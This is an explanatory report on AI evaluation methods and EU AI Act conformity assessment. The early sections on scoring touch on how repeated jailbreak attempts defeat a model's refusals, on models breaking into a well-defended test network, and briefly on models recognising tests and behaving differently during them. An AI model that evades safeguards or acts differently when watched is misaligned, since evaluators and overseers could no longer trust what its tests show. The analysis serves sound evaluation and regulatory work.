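When testing for a dangerous capability, it is usually right to count a model as capable if it succeeds at least once, because an attacker can keep trying. If a model broke into networks like Zero Energy only one time in ten, at $168 per attempt, an attacker would spend about $1,680 per successful break-in. This rule overstates the danger when failed attempts are expensive or alert the defenders.

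A company that wants a model to pay its invoices needs it to work every time, so the same model would look unreliable for that use.

Safeguards have to hold against repeated attempts. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 independent tries on average, the probability of at least one failure in 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Keeping that probability below 5% over 1,000 tries would require a failure rate of no more than about one in 19,500. GPT-6 Astra's refusal rate of 91.5% is far below this standard. If each jailbreak attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker making twenty attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

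That calculation is probably too simple. A rate of 91.5% could mean that every jailbreak works sometimes, or that about one in twelve works every time and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating a failed jailbreak is pointless, but an attacker who learns of a working one needs only one attempt. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to users it considers high-risk, so getting past one refusal doesn't necessarily lead to a successful attack. Evaluators should report results for each type of attack as well as the average.

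### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) applied both scoring rules to tasks that are easy for most people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They wrote 136 families of four closely related questions, 544 in all, and gave each question to 18 models six times.

They used the six answers to estimate how a model would do on four tries. If *c* of the six are correct, the chance that four answers drawn at random are all correct is the number of ways to choose four of the *c* correct ones, divided by 15, the number of ways to choose any four of the six. A model that gets five out of six right therefore scores 5/15, or 33%, on this measure. It scores 100% for getting at least one of the four right, since it made only one mistake.

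The strictest measure requires four correct answers to each of the four questions in a family, 16 in all. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try but averaged 86% on this measure. Here are the results for three of the 18 models:

| Model | One try | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
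| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in every run, but in some families of simple questions it still gets at least one of the 16 wrong. The gap between it and Claude Opus 5.5 grows from 6.6 percentage points on one try to 29.4 on the strictest measure.

The table also shows why assuming that tries are independent is risky. If GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.8% chance of being right on every try, regardless of the question, it would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. It does so 92.4% of the time because its mistakes are concentrated on particular questions, which it gets wrong on nearly every try. Asking those questions again rarely helps, but a user who knows which ones they are can avoid them.

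Failures on different questions within a family are much closer to independent. Kelly and colleagues found that failing one question only weakly predicts failing its near-copies. A developer who tests one version of a question therefore cannot assume the model will handle a slightly different one.

Test results also depend on the model's settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% on the strictest measure at low reasoning effort and 67.6% at its highest setting. An evaluator who tested for a dangerous capability at low effort could badly underestimate what the model can do.

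The exam does not show that models are less reliable than people, because each person answered only the original version of a question, once. People got 90.8% of these questions right, a lower score than the best models achieved on one try. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the scores do not estimate how often models fail at simple tasks in general. The results are more useful for finding weaknesses. Mistakes in reading images accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

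The way a test treats refusals affects its scores. Kelly and colleagues counted a refusal to answer a harmless question as a failure, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's result from 67.4% to 63.0%. This makes sense in a test of reliability, but in a test of dangerous capabilities it would confuse what a model can do with what it is willing to do.

### Whether a test measures what its name says

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports a claim about what the test is supposed to measure. It is harder to establish for tests of "reasoning" or "harmlessness" than for the pull test on a toy rabbit's eye, because nobody can observe those two qualities directly.

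For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) from papers at leading AI conferences. They found that 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Just over half of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

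The review mostly covers academic papers published up to 2024, so it is not direct evidence about a range like Zero Energy. But developers and regulators can easily repeat the same mistakes. For example, exam questions written for people without calculators tend to use convenient numbers. A model that does well on them may still struggle with larger numbers, so it would be misleading to report its score as "mathematical ability".

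Bean and colleagues recommend precisely defining the quality being tested, choosing representative tasks, and testing separately for skills that might distort the result. For instance, a model that knows the answer may fail because it doesn't follow a benchmark's strict answer format. Allowing another try can show whether the problem is the model's knowledge or its formatting.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) adds a statistical check. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others (convergent validity). The scores should be less closely related to those on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). A simple model of this is

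*x* = *λθ* + *ε*,

where *x* is a model's score, *θ* its hidden ability, *λ* how strongly the benchmark reflects that ability, and *ε* everything else that affects the score. If all the quantities are on a standard scale and two benchmarks each have a *λ* of 0.9, their scores should correlate at 0.81, provided they have nothing else in common.

Tests of different abilities often rank models in the same order, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. Matching rankings on a mathematics test and a reading test therefore don't show that the two measure the same ability. Comparing scores across tests to check what each one measures also requires many models and many tests. Evaluators of a rare and dangerous capability may have only one good test and three models to try it on.

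They can instead make the test more realistic and document the remaining differences. The Code gives this as one way to show that results apply outside the test. Adding a security team to Zero Energy would show whether the models can break in unnoticed. But realistic tests can also be dangerous. After the August incident, the UK institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests. It had resumed most of its work by October. The new restrictions protect outsiders, but they may also give an agent fewer options than a real attacker would have.

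Models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

### Leaked questions and tests that become too easy

If a model's training data included test questions or close copies of them, its score partly reflects memorization. The risk is higher when researchers reuse old material in a benchmark, as they did in more than a third of those Bean and colleagues reviewed.

The usual remedy is to keep questions secret. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and withheld the other 432. Outsiders can inspect the published ones for errors but must trust the researchers about the rest. These researchers work for Google, whose own models are in the ranking, although OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first. Secret questions can also leak during testing, because an evaluator has to send them to the developer's model. The Code addresses this by barring signatories from training on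 the inputs or outputs of independent evaluators' tests without permission.

Published tests can carry a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the test in their training data and remove it. The string works only if developers search for it and nobody has copied the questions without it. Evaluators can also change names, numbers or details in old questions. A model that scores much lower on the new versions has probably memorised the originals.

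Keeping a test secret does not stop it from becoming too easy. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. By November, two models had solved the far harder Zero Energy. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

When every new model passes a test, success rates can no longer distinguish between them, but time and cost still can for a while. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but the newer model needed little more than a third of the time and cost about 60% less. Defenders can also use these measurements to judge how cheap attacks are becoming.

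Evaluators can include harder levels from the start, as Irregular did with the elite challenges that neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved. But difficulty is hard to predict: both models succeeded more often on challenges labelled hard than on those labelled medium, so the labels may reflect what is difficult for people more than what is difficult for models.

Losing a hard test matters most when a developer wants to show that a model is not dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the Zero Energy range were some evidence that it could not break into a well-defended network alone. When a newer model solves the range, evaluators need a harder test to rule out more advanced capabilities, and the last one took five months to build. Until they have one, it is cautious to assume that the model has those capabilities and to judge its release on the strength of its safeguards.

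## How an AI system is assessed against the requirements

Before a provider can sell a high-risk AI system in the EU, someone must check whether test results and other evidence show that the system complies with Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act. Under Article 43, the provider usually does this itself. Notified bodies assess some biometric systems and many AI systems in regulated products. General-purpose models do not go through this procedure, though a high-risk system built on one does.

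### Choosing the route

Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Article 43 comes down to four questions, which a provider can answer in order:

1. Is the system high-risk? If not, it needs no conformity assessment. A provider that considers a system with an Annex III use to pose no significant risk must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database.
2. Does a product law in Section A of Annex I cover it? These laws deal with medical devices, toys and lifts, among other products. The provider follows the product law's own procedure and adds the AI Act's requirements to it, even if the system also has a use listed in Annex III.
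3. Is it a biometric system? This means remote identification, emotion recognition or sorting people by sensitive characteristics. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications can choose between internal control and a notified body. Any other provider needs a notified body.
4. Does it have another use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education or credit scoring? The provider must use internal control.

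Cars, aircraft and, since 2026, machinery are in Section B of Annex I, where the sector's own law governs the assessment.

In practice, biometric providers do not yet have the choice in the third question. The only AI standard cited by October 2026 covers almost none of Articles 9 to 15, and there are no common specifications, so these providers would need a notified body. If the Commission later cites a standard with a restriction, the notified body will have to assess only the restricted part.

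The provider of a hiring tool must use internal control. It can pay a laboratory to test the tool, but the laboratory's report is not a certificate under the Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) estimates that the vast majority of Annex III systems will go through internal control.

In 2026 the European Parliament and Council added a special rule for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for those that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. If such a system needs outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for the assessment. The Commission delegates the work to a notified body, which the provider pays directly. AI in regulated products is exempt from the part of the rule on companies' own models, so these assessments will probably be mostly of biometric systems.

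A national market surveillance authority can also make an emergency exception and allow a system into use before the assessment is finished, for instance to protect public security or people's lives, but only if it concludes that the system meets the requirements. In urgent cases the police can start using a system and ask for permission during or after its use. If the authority refuses, the police must stop using it at once and discard the results.

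### Internal control: a CV-screening tool

Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks applicants for nursing jobs. The company's main evidence that it meets the requirements is the technical documentation. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. The file must describe the tool's purpose and design, the origin and labelling of the data, the risk management system and the plan for monitoring the tool after sale. It must also explain why the chosen performance measures are appropriate, and include test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. Small, medium-sized and slightly larger companies may use a simplified form.

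The company then makes the three checks in *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*:

1. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets Articles 9 to 15.
3. It verifies that the design process and the monitoring after sale match the documentation.

The second check involves the most judgement. Annex IV requires accuracy figures for specific groups, so the file might show that the tool wrongly rejects 4% of qualified applicants overall but 11% of those who trained abroad. The company could retrain the tool, warn hospitals in the instructions, or decide that 11% is acceptable and explain why. An authority can challenge that decision later, but nobody outside the company has to agree with it before the tool goes on sale.

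The third check can catch simpler mistakes. For example, if the engineers changed the model after the final tests, the file describes an earlier version of the product than the one on sale.

Once the company is satisfied that the tool meets the requirements, it signs an EU declaration of conformity "under the sole responsibility of the provider" and keeps it for ten years. It also adds a CE marking, which can be digital, and registers itself and the tool in the EU database.

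A substantial modification requires a new assessment. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes this rule as one of the Act's three mechanisms for dealing with systems that change, along with the initial assessment and monitoring after sale. Under internal control, the company initially decides whether a change is substantial, so it has a reason to describe a major retraining as routine maintenance to avoid repeating the whole assessment.

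### The notified-body route: a face-recognition system

Suppose a company sells a system that searches stadium video for people on a list of banned visitors, in a country where this is legal. The system performs remote biometric identification. Software that unlocks a phone by checking that the user is its owner doesn't belong to this category, because it only confirms a claimed identity.

Without complete standards, the company must use a notified body. The European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out the procedure:

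1. **Application:** the company submits its quality management documents, a list of the AI systems they cover and the technical documentation for each. It declares that it has not made the same application to another notified body.
2. **Audit:** the notified body decides whether the quality management system meets Article 17.
3. **Documentation and data:** the body examines the technical file. Where its task requires this, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if appropriate.
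4. **Tests:** the body can demand more evidence or further tests. If the company's own tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
5. **Access to the model:** the body can examine the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary, all other reasonable means have failed and it gives reasons for the request.
6. **Decision:** the body issues a certificate or refuses with detailed reasons. If the training data did not meet the requirements, the company must retrain the system before it applies again.
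7. **Changes:** the company reports any planned change that could affect compliance or the system's purpose. The body decides whether to approve it with a supplement to the certificate or require a new assessment.
8. **Surveillance:** the body audits the company periodically and may test the system again.

Access to the data can reveal gaps that a summary would hide. If the company tested 10,000 faces but only 80 belonged to people over 75, the system could make no mistakes on those 80 and still have an error rate of about 3.7% for that age group. The body could ask for more tests on older people. It could do this without the model's parameters, by feeding new photographs into the system and counting the mistakes, but it might need the parameters to find out why the system fails.

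This access could conflict with Article 4a's ban on sharing sensitive data collected for bias tests. Remote access might reduce the privacy risk, but the body would still see the data.

The certificate is valid for up to four years, and the company can ask for an extension after a reassessment. The notified body can suspend or withdraw it if the system no longer complies. The body must tell the other notified bodies when it refuses or withdraws a certificate, which makes it harder for a company to hide a rejection and apply to another.

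A company cannot choose its assessor if its customer is the police rather than a stadium. The market surveillance authority acts as the notified body for systems intended for law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities.

Emotion recognition belongs to the same biometric category. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports a self-assessment of a facial emotion recognition system, using a catalogue of checks from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The paper stresses that this structured evaluation was not the conformity assessment required by law. A provider that wanted to sell the system today could not use such a catalogue in place of the notified body.

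### The product-law route: an AI medical device

Software that looks for strokes in brain scans is a medical device. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that diagnostic software belongs to class III, the highest risk class, if decisions based on it could cause death or irreversible harm. All four work at the German Accreditation Body, but the views in the article are their own.

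A manufacturer of a class III device normally has two options under the Medical Devices Regulation. A notified body can assess the manufacturer's quality management system and technical documentation, or it can examine a representative version of the device, after which a further procedure is used to verify that the products conform to that version.

Whichever option the manufacturer chooses, the assessment must also cover Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act. For the stroke detector, the body would check whether the training scans represent the patients hospitals will use it on, whether radiologists can override its advice, and whether it keeps suitable logs. Since the 2026 amendments, the Act also requires an assessment of the quality management system under Article 17, and most of Annex VII applies, including its rules on data access, testing and surveillance.

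The manufacturer can add the AI procedures to its existing quality management system and sign a single declaration of conformity for all the EU laws that require one. Certificates can last five years for AI in regulated products and four years for biometric systems.

### How the product laws decide which AI is high-risk

The stroke detector's procedure is one of many. Jacobs and colleagues mapped which products can use each procedure in the product laws of Annex I, Section A. Most of these laws draw on a common EU set of eight procedures, called modules A to H, some with variants. Every module is available for at least some products. In module A, the manufacturer checks its own production. In module B, a notified body examines a product type, and in module H, it approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system.

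The module closest to Annex VII is H1, which combines a quality system audit with a design examination. But Jacobs and colleagues found it only in the laws on lifts and cableways. Most product laws use procedures that differ considerably from the one legislators designed for AI.

The choice of module also affects which AI systems are high-risk, because AI in a product is high-risk only if the product law requires outside assessment. AI in a dangerous machine deserves more attention than AI in a harmless one, but legislators mostly wrote the product laws without AI in mind, so these laws may not account for how AI can make a simple product more dangerous.

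EU law treats ordinary sunglasses as protective equipment of the lowest category and lets the manufacturer check them itself. If the manufacturer added AI that adjusts the tint, a fault could darken the lenses as a driver entered a tunnel. The AI would be a safety component because its failure endangers people, but it would not be high-risk, because the law on protective equipment does not require a notified body to assess sunglasses.

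Jacobs and colleagues point to a more serious gap in the rules on medical devices. Custom-made devices need no outside assessment, even in a high risk class, unless they are class III implants. Custom-made diagnostic software could therefore make life-and-death recommendations without having to meet any of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Jacobs and colleagues consider this an urgent flaw that legislators probably did not intend.

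### What the 2026 amendments fixed

The journal accepted the article in March 2026 and published it on 17 July, a week before the amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal. Some of the article's criticisms therefore concern rules that have since changed, or a Commission proposal that legislators did not adopt in full.

| Criticism by Jacobs and colleagues | Amended AI Act | Still valid? |
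|---|---|---|
| Product laws decide which AI is high-risk but mostly ignore AI-specific risks | Keeps this approach | Yes |
| Most custom-made medical devices escape the high-risk rules | No change | Yes |
| It is unclear whether AI is high-risk if the manufacturer can avoid a notified body by applying standards | Explains when a manufacturer of a high-risk product can use this option | Largely resolved |
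| Some product procedures include no audit or surveillance of quality management | Requires both | Mostly resolved |
| The Commission's proposal could have allowed an audit without tests of the AI system | Keeps the provisions on data access and tests | Resolved |
| Internal control includes no surveillance by an outside body | No change | Yes |

The amendments narrow the high-risk category slightly. For example, a product that needs outside assessment only because it might interfere with radio signals no longer counts as high-risk if the interference does not affect health or safety.

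The plush rabbit has a motor and AI that protects children's fingers. Under the rule on standards, its manufacturer can avoid a notified body only if it has applied both the toy standards and AI standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the system. As long as these are missing, the manufacturer needs a notified body.

A later sentence in the same paragraph could cause confusion because it says that manufacturers do not need a notified body "only because" a product contains high-risk AI. The two rules are compatible if outside assessment is triggered by a failure to apply the AI standards, and not by the presence of AI alone. *AI Agents Under EU Law*, written before the amendments, says that all Annex I systems need outside assessment, which is now too broad.

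It is also unclear how the new audit rules work for a manufacturer that avoids using a notified body. The amended Act requires an assessment of the manufacturer's quality management system under Annex VII, but every step of that annex is written for a notified body to carry out.

### Limiting requirements that overlap

Medical device law already requires manufacturers to manage risks and document their products. Under the new Article 2(13) of the AI Act, the Commission may limit requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 when a product law in Section A provides equivalent or better protection. The limitation must not reduce the Act's overall level of protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements are affected.

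This could save work without making products less safe. If two laws require the same record, for example, a second copy adds no protection. But equivalence is harder to judge for broader duties. A product law's risk management rules may cover electric shocks and infections thoroughly but miss a model that performs worse for one group of patients. In recital 37 of the amending regulation, the legislators list bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness as risks for which the AI Act complements the product laws. It would be safer for the Commission to start with narrow duties such as record-keeping and leave those on data quality and accuracy unchanged.

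Legislators also took less drastic steps to reduce duplication. The Commission must request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product laws together, and it must publish guidelines on how to do so by 1 August 2027. A system that meets certain conditions under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act.

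### Why a certified management system is not enough

Under Annex VII, approving a quality management system and certifying an AI system are separate decisions. One approval can cover many systems, but each system's technical documentation needs its own examination.

The maker of the stroke detector could follow all its procedures and still accept a detector that misses one stroke in five, or overlook a type of scanner that produces unusual images.

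Auditors also usually work with samples. If one of a company's 20 AI systems is faulty and an auditor picks three at random for close inspection, there is an 85% chance that the faulty one is not among them. Sampling may be acceptable in an audit of how the company works, but it provides little evidence about any particular product. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* makes the same point about ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

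Testing the product alone is not enough either. Jacobs and colleagues argue that a single inspection is inconclusive for a system that keeps learning or whose behaviour is hard to predict. A stroke detector may pass inspection and then get worse after the hospital buys a new scanner. Detecting the decline depends on the manufacturer's monitoring, which is part of its quality management system. This is why Jacobs and colleagues wanted both the product and the quality management system to be assessed, and why the final amendments are better than the Commission's proposal.

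### The dispute over self-assessment

*Recital 125*, reproduced on a European Commission page, explains why legislators preferred internal control. Professional certifiers had experience with product safety, but hiring or credit-scoring systems pose different kinds of risk. The legislators therefore limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase".

Lack of expertise is a serious problem. A laboratory that knows how to test a lift may not know how to judge whether a collection of CVs is representative. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) found few concrete guides for turning the legal requirements into checks, and uneven readiness across member states. They proposed a guide that breaks each requirement into smaller ones and assigns verification activities to them. Until such methods are common, a provider may understand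 its system's weaknesses much better than an outsider.

Assessors are also scarce. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, no member state had formally designated a notified body under the AI Act by early 2026. If every hiring, education and credit-scoring system had needed a certificate, providers might have had to wait a long time to sell even good products. Outside assessment also costs money, which is a bigger burden for a start-up with one product than for a large company.

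A provider that uses internal control must still meet the requirements and keep the evidence, which authorities can inspect. They can also impose penalties. But *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) warns that more documentation in a process the provider controls does not necessarily provide independent verification. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) notes that most providers may assess their own compliance, including with the accuracy requirement. A provider can therefore choose the accuracy measure, set the limit, run the test and interpret the result.

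An honest provider can still underestimate its system's error rate. Suppose its engineers test 20 versions of a CV-screening tool on the same 400 applications and keep the one with the fewest mistakes. If every version has a true error rate of 5%, and their mistakes are independent, the lowest measured rate will typically be about 3%. The file would then contain a genuine test report with an error rate that is too low. A notified body could discover this by testing the chosen version on new applications, but internal control does not require anyone outside the company to do so.

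Providers have some reason to be careful, because they can be sued under product liability law even if their product has a CE marking. But claimants must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered a kind of damage the law covers, and that the defect caused it. A rejected applicant who never saw the tool's ranking would struggle to prove any of this.

The argument from expertise also fits the Act's own rules badly. If standards are missing, a face-recognition provider must go to a notified body, even though the body then has the least guidance on what to check, while a hiring-tool provider assesses itself. Missing standards alone give no technical reason to accept self-assessment for hiring tools but not for face recognition. Legislators may have considered biometric systems more dangerous, or few enough for the available assessors to handle, but a biased hiring tool can also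 affect thousands of people.

The strongest argument for internal control is that notified bodies lack capacity, but that can change. Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend all or part of the notified-body procedure to the other uses in Annex III. It must consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have enough resources.

For hiring tools, the Commission could start with independent tests on new data rather than a full audit. This would address the provider's conflict of interest where it matters most and take less of the assessors' time. The tests would need a common method, because otherwise the notified body would just replace the provider's opinion with its own. The Commission will also need evidence about how well internal control works, but the duties for these systems do not begin until December 2027. Much of that evidence will come from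 incident reports that the providers themselves submit.

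## How the assessing organisations are designated and supervised

A notified body in one member state can issue a certificate that allows a face-recognition system onto the market throughout the EU. The other countries therefore have to trust the national authority that designated the body. They can object before the body starts work, and the Commission can end the designation later. In early 2026, no member state had designated a notified body under the AI Act, so these safeguards were still untested under it.

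### From application to listing

Suppose a certification company in Copenhagen wants to assess face-recognition systems. Osborne Clarke's text of Articles 28 to 35 sets out the steps:

1. **Application:** the company applies to the notifying authority of the country where it is established. It describes the procedures it wants to carry out and the types of AI system it is competent to assess.
2. **Proof of competence:** it attaches an accreditation certificate if it has one. Otherwise it must supply documents that let the authority verify its competence and keep checking it.
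3. **Independence:** the company must be independent of the providers it assesses, their competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the systems. Its managers and assessors may not help to design or market high-risk AI, or do consultancy work that could compromise their judgement.
4. **Staff and insurance:** it needs enough permanently available staff who know the relevant types of AI, the data and the legal requirements. It also needs liability insurance, unless the state assumes liability.
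5. **Notification:** if the company meets the requirements, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states.
6. **Objection period:** they have two weeks to object if the company is accredited and two months if it relies on other evidence. If anyone objects, the Commission consults those involved and decides whether the designation is justified.
7. **Listing:** the Commission gives the body an identification number and publishes its name and permitted activities. The public database for this is called NANDO.

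Another country has only two weeks to examine an unfamiliar company, a deadline that makes sense only if the accreditation body has already assessed the company thoroughly.

The authority designates each organisation for particular types of AI, which it identifies with codes. The Copenhagen company would need AIB 0201, for remote biometric identification, and probably AIH 0204, for systems that process images and video. A body that assesses the stroke detector would need the code for medical devices instead of the biometric one. The codes should stop a specialist in text analysis from certifying a camera system, but some are broad, such as AIH 0401, which covers all "emerging" technologies that have no other code, including AI agents.

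Hiring tools have no code because their providers assess the tools themselves. If the Commission ever required outside assessment of these tools, it could add a code without a new law.

The notifying authority must also avoid conflicts of interest. It must not sell assessments or consultancy, and officials who examined an applicant must not decide on its designation. A member state can leave the examination and later monitoring to its national accreditation body.

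### Monitoring and withdrawal

A notified body must give the notifying authority any relevant documents the authority requests, including those the body received from providers. The body can subcontract work if the provider agrees, but it remains fully responsible for the result.

If the authority has sufficient reason to think that a body no longer meets the requirements, it must investigate and give the body a chance to respond. It can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. The Commission can also investigate, and can take the same measures itself if it finds a failure that the member state does not correct.

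Withdrawing a body's designation can invalidate its customers' certificates. Suppose the Copenhagen company loses its designation after certifying 30 systems. The authority must assess the effect on the certificates and have the company suspend or withdraw any it should not have issued. The others can remain valid for nine months, but only if a national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. That body must finish its assessment within 12 months of the withdrawal.

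This arrangement depends on a second body with spare capacity. If only one or two bodies are designated for biometric systems, an authority may hesitate to withdraw a designation because lawful products could lose their certificates along with faulty ones.

### What accreditation does and does not establish

A national accreditation body judges an assessor against harmonised standards and any additional rules for the assessor's sector, according to *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/375* (2026). Each country has one such body, which acts as a public authority and does not operate for profit.

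The applicable standard depends on the assessor's work. Jacobs and colleagues describe the first three standards in the table. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for auditors who certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

| Standard | Whom it covers | What they can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | The result of a test | Whether the result is good enough, and whether it was the right test |
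| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, services and processes | Whether a product meets specified requirements | Whether those requirements are strict enough |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Auditors of management systems | Whether a company's procedures meet a standard | Whether a particular product works |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Auditors of AI management systems | Whether a company manages AI according to ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether a particular AI system is safe, and whether the company complies with Article 17 |

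A laboratory might test the stroke detector and find that it misses 6% of strokes. A product certifier would decide whether 6% is acceptable for the intended use. An auditor of AI management systems would check whether the manufacturer has a working procedure for noticing if the figure rises to 10%, and could be satisfied with the company's policies without looking at the 6%.

According to Jacobs and colleagues, neither the AI Act nor any member state has prescribed a standard for bodies that carry out the Annex VII procedure. European co-operation for Accreditation, the association of national accreditation bodies, recommends ISO/IEC 17065 because the procedure includes an examination of the technical documentation as well as an audit. The recommendation is not binding, but it should keep one country from accepting auditors whom another would consider unqualified.

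Some product laws allow a procedure based on the manufacturer's quality system. For several of these laws, the association recommends ISO/IEC 17021-1, with the added requirement that auditors know enough about the product to make professional judgements. Jacobs and colleagues consider this sufficient for AI. That seems right only if "the product" includes the AI inside it, since an auditor who understands boat hulls may know nothing about the model that steers the boat.

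Laboratories are normally accredited for particular test methods, but the European standards on accuracy and robustness are still drafts. A laboratory can develop and validate its own method, though two accredited laboratories might then report different error rates for the same system.

DEKRA, a large German testing and certification company, announced in *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI* on 10 March 2026 that it was the first body accredited for biometric systems under the AI Act. Accreditation is an important step towards designation and would shorten the objection period to two weeks, but it does not by itself entitle a company to issue certificates under the Act. Before paying for an assessment, a provider should check that NANDO lists the assessor for the type of system being assessed.

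### Which countries have named an authority

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that a week before the deadline, 21 of the 27 had not submitted a national law to put the Act into effect, and 13 had not announced their choices of authority. It attributes the delays to disputes over which agency should get which powers, slow legislative procedures and national politics, including an early election in Germany.

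The position had improved by 17 June 2026, but two-thirds of the member states still had not finished. The Future of Life Institute sorted them as follows:

| Status | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both authorities designated (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| One authority designated, or plans announced (12) | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
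| Neither designated (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

The Copenhagen company could apply to the Danish Agency for Digital Government, but a competitor in Lisbon would not have known where to apply because Portugal had not identified a notifying authority.

The countries have organised the work differently. Hungary chose its existing accreditation authority, while Slovenia appointed five notifying authorities for different types of AI. In Cyprus, the Commissioner of Communications both designates notified bodies and supervises products on the market. This is efficient for a small country, but if a certified product turns out to be dangerous, the same office may have to investigate a body it approved.

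As of June, Germany's parliament had not yet passed the draft law that would make the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) the notifying authority. The delay matters beyond Germany because several of Europe's largest certification companies are based there. The agency is already the notifying authority for radio equipment. According to its *Notification* page, existing authorities for products such as medical devices will take on the AI work in their fields unless legislators decide otherwise.

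### What the 2026 amendments changed

Many assessors of AI in products will be companies that are already notified bodies for those products. The European Parliament and Council tried to spare them a second full procedure by amending Articles 28 to 30:

- **One application:** a company can apply for designation under the AI Act and a product law together, and undergo one assessment for both. Existing notified bodies can use this procedure too.
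- **One AI designation:** a body that works under several product laws, such as those on toys and lifts, applies only once under the AI Act.
- **A familiar authority:** the authority for the product law also handles the joint application, unless the member state chooses another.
- **Reuse of documents:** a body can use documents and certificates from its earlier designations as evidence.
- **Common codes:** authorities must use the new list of codes when they notify a body.

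The joint application is available only if the product law provides for it, so legislators may have to change that law before applicants benefit.

An amendment to Article 43 also temporarily allows bodies notified under a product law to assess the AI in products covered by that law before they have an AI Act designation, but they must apply for one by 28 January 2028. Their existing notification must show that they meet the AI Act's rules on independence and competence, including the rule on staff with AI expertise. A body that an authority examined in 2020 for its knowledge of implants and X-ray machines may struggle to show this.

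Recital 18 describes the transitional period as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end six months before the duties for AI in products begin. The article itself sets only a deadline for applying, so a body still waiting for a decision in the spring of 2028 could argue that it may continue, but relying on its certificate would be risky for a manufacturer.

### The warning from medical-device assessors

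Team-NB, the European association of medical-device notified bodies, warned in October 2025 that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" AI regulation (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). In a later statement, written before the amendments were final, Team-NB predicted that designation procedures might not start until early 2027, even if legislators acted quickly. That would leave about a year and a half to designate the bodies and assess the devices before August 2028. Team-NB expected bottlenecks and differences between countries, and a "failed implementation" for medical devices if policy did not change.

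Team-NB has an interest in the matter, since its members would benefit from an easier procedure and more time. Legislators have since adopted the codes that the association was waiting for. But the slow progress in naming authorities and the recent history of Team-NB's own industry both support its forecast.

In 2017 the EU adopted a stricter Medical Devices Regulation, which required every notified body to apply for a new designation. Applications opened in November 2017, and the first body was designated in January 2019. By January 2023 there were 36. Manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications for certificates by October 2022, and the bodies had issued 1,990. The Commission reported that a certificate typically took 13 to 18 months. To avoid shortages of devices in hospitals, legislators extended the transition period for many older products to the end of 2027 or 2028.

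If AI designations open in early 2027 and also take 14 months, the first bodies will be ready in spring 2028. Even a fairly quick assessment of a new stroke detector could then run past August. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because medical-device designations involve a joint inspection by experts from several countries and the Commission, and the AI Act does not require such an inspection for a separate application. Devices already on the market can stay there unless their design changes significantly, so the delay would mainly affect new products and major updates.

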